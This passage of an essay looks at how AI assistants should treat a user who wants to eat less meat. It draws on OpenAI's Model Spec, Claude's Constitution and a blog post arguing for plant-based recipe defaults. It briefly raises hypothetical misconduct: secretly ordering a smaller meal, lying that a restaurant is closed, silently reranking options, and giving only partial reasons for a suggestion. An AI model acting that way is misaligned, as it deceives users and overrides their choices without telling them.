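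According to the paper, a good general-purpose assistant wouldn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that her preferences in one setting apply in another, so it wouldn't treat Friday's dinner like Sunday's. When a choice is hard, it would help her understand the options and leave the decision to her. It would recognise that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and would let those values change without manipulating them.

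On Friday these standards partly conflict. Giving priority to Dana's values favours the beans, if her plan reflects those values, but leaving the decision to her favours the burger. Reminding her of the plan and then obeying her partly meets both standards. The paper doesn't claim to have a final list of standards, and suggests that society should work one out.

According to the paper, a good assistant would also respect other people's interests and might refuse to harm them directly. Someone who thinks that cattle have interests could argue that this applies to ordering a burger. By ordinary standards, though, a waiter who refuses to serve the beef on the menu is a bad waiter. Standards based on existing roles will tend to permit whatever most people already accept, unless the people negotiating those standards decide otherwise.

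### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out rules for how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's February 2025 announcement of a new version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, presented most of the rules as defaults that users can override. It also described part of the document as balancing users' autonomy with precautions against harm. The rules rank instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI first, then developers who build products on its models, then users. This ranking alone can't settle Dana's case, because both instructions come from her.

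The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the system works well only if a model follows the spirit of its rules and people's implicit requests. Dana's request in January was arguably an implicit request about evenings like Friday. The Model Spec also tells models to "highlight possible misalignments" with users' broader goals, according to *Plant-Based Defaults*, a blog post about the recipes AI assistants suggest. A brief reminder would do this.

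OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that people need to understand how and why AI is treating them as it does. So if an assistant mentions meat because a user asked in January for help eating less of it, the assistant should tell her that. If it quietly moved a bean burger to the top of a list instead, she might never know why.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, is a long description of the character the company wants its model Claude to have. It asks Claude to consider what people want right now, their deeper goals and their unstated standards. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

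Anthropic's guidance for Claude includes an example of respecting autonomy. If a user wants to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. For Dana, who wants to eat less meat but asks for a burger, this means reminding her of her goal and then ordering the burger.

Several of their other instructions limit how Claude could do this. They don't want it to moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, or to check in more than a simple task requires, so it should probably not raise the subject again that evening. It shouldn't deliver a watered-down version of a task without telling the user, so it can't secretly order a smaller burger. And it should basically never lie, so it can't pretend the burger place is closed.

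Askell and Carlsmith are less definite about what to do if Dana ignores the reminder every Friday for three months. They regard enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive and paternalism as disrespectful, and they leave Claude to use its judgment. Claude could reasonably ask her one weekday morning whether she still wants to cut down, and stop the reminders if she doesn't.

They also accept reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. If Dana only wants to eat less meat, she could happily rely on reminders for years. If she wants to become someone who orders the beans without being reminded, the assistant should gradually phase out the reminders. Aaltola had a similar worry about nudges.

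The case would be harder if Dana, like Alice, had told the assistant in January to refuse meat even when she insisted. Respect for her autonomy could then support following either instruction, because both concern her own life. The assistant might refuse for ten minutes and then order the meat. That seems enough for a dinner she could easily order elsewhere.

### Recipes for people who haven't said what they want

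Many people ask an assistant for a quick dinner idea without mentioning meat. *Plant-Based Defaults* describes asking ChatGPT for one and getting a recipe for garlic butter shrimp. The post proposes that when users haven't stated a preference, an assistant should suggest a plant-based recipe and offer to adapt it. In its sample reply, the assistant recommends a chickpea stir-fry as healthy, affordable and good for the planet, then asks whether the user would like a version with chicken or beef.

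The post estimates that this could spare over nine million animals a year:

1. If 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million users ask for a recipe each day, that is 5 million meals.
2. If half of them leave the choice open, the assistant could suggest a plant-based dish for 2.5 million.
3. If the suggestion changes 30% of those meals, people eat 750,000 fewer animal-based meals a day, or about 273 million a year.
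4. If every 30 of those meals would have used one animal, that spares about nine million animals.

The author calls these assumptions conservative, but the 30% is a guess. Support for it comes from a review in which people chose 53% to 87% fewer meat options when plant-based meals were the default. People in such studies, as in the Dutch cafeteria, get the default meal unless they ask for another. But someone reading a recipe still has to buy and cook the chickpeas, and may already have chicken in the fridge. The number of animals also depends heavily on what the chickpeas replace, since a plate of shrimp contains many animals and a burger only a small part of one.

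One objection is that the assistant would impose its makers' values on people who only wanted a recipe. The post replies that the present defaults aren't neutral either, because an assistant that suggests shrimp endorses the usual way of eating. This is a good answer to the claim that a meat recipe expresses no values, but it doesn't show that the plant-based default is the right one. A company could instead have its assistant suggest whatever most people asking would like, or offer one dish with meat and one without. One reader who tried the same question with a Claude model got a chicken recipe with a note that tofu would work too.

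The sample reply is also less open than it looks. The post's main concern is the suffering of farmed animals, but the reply gives only health, cost and the planet as reasons. A user who later found out the main reason might feel misled. The reply could easily add that the recipe spares animals, though some people would find this preachy.

Dana has already told her assistant that she wants to eat less meat, so it doesn't need this argument. When she asks for a quick dinner, it can suggest chickpeas because she has asked for that kind of help, and if she asks for a burger recipe, it can give her one. Someone who has never mentioned meat has given the assistant no such reason, and surveys suggest that most people have no firm plan to cut down soon. The case for suggesting chickpeas first to everyone therefore has to rest mainly on the animals, the climate or people's health, and an assistant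 that does this should be willing to tell users which of these is the reason.
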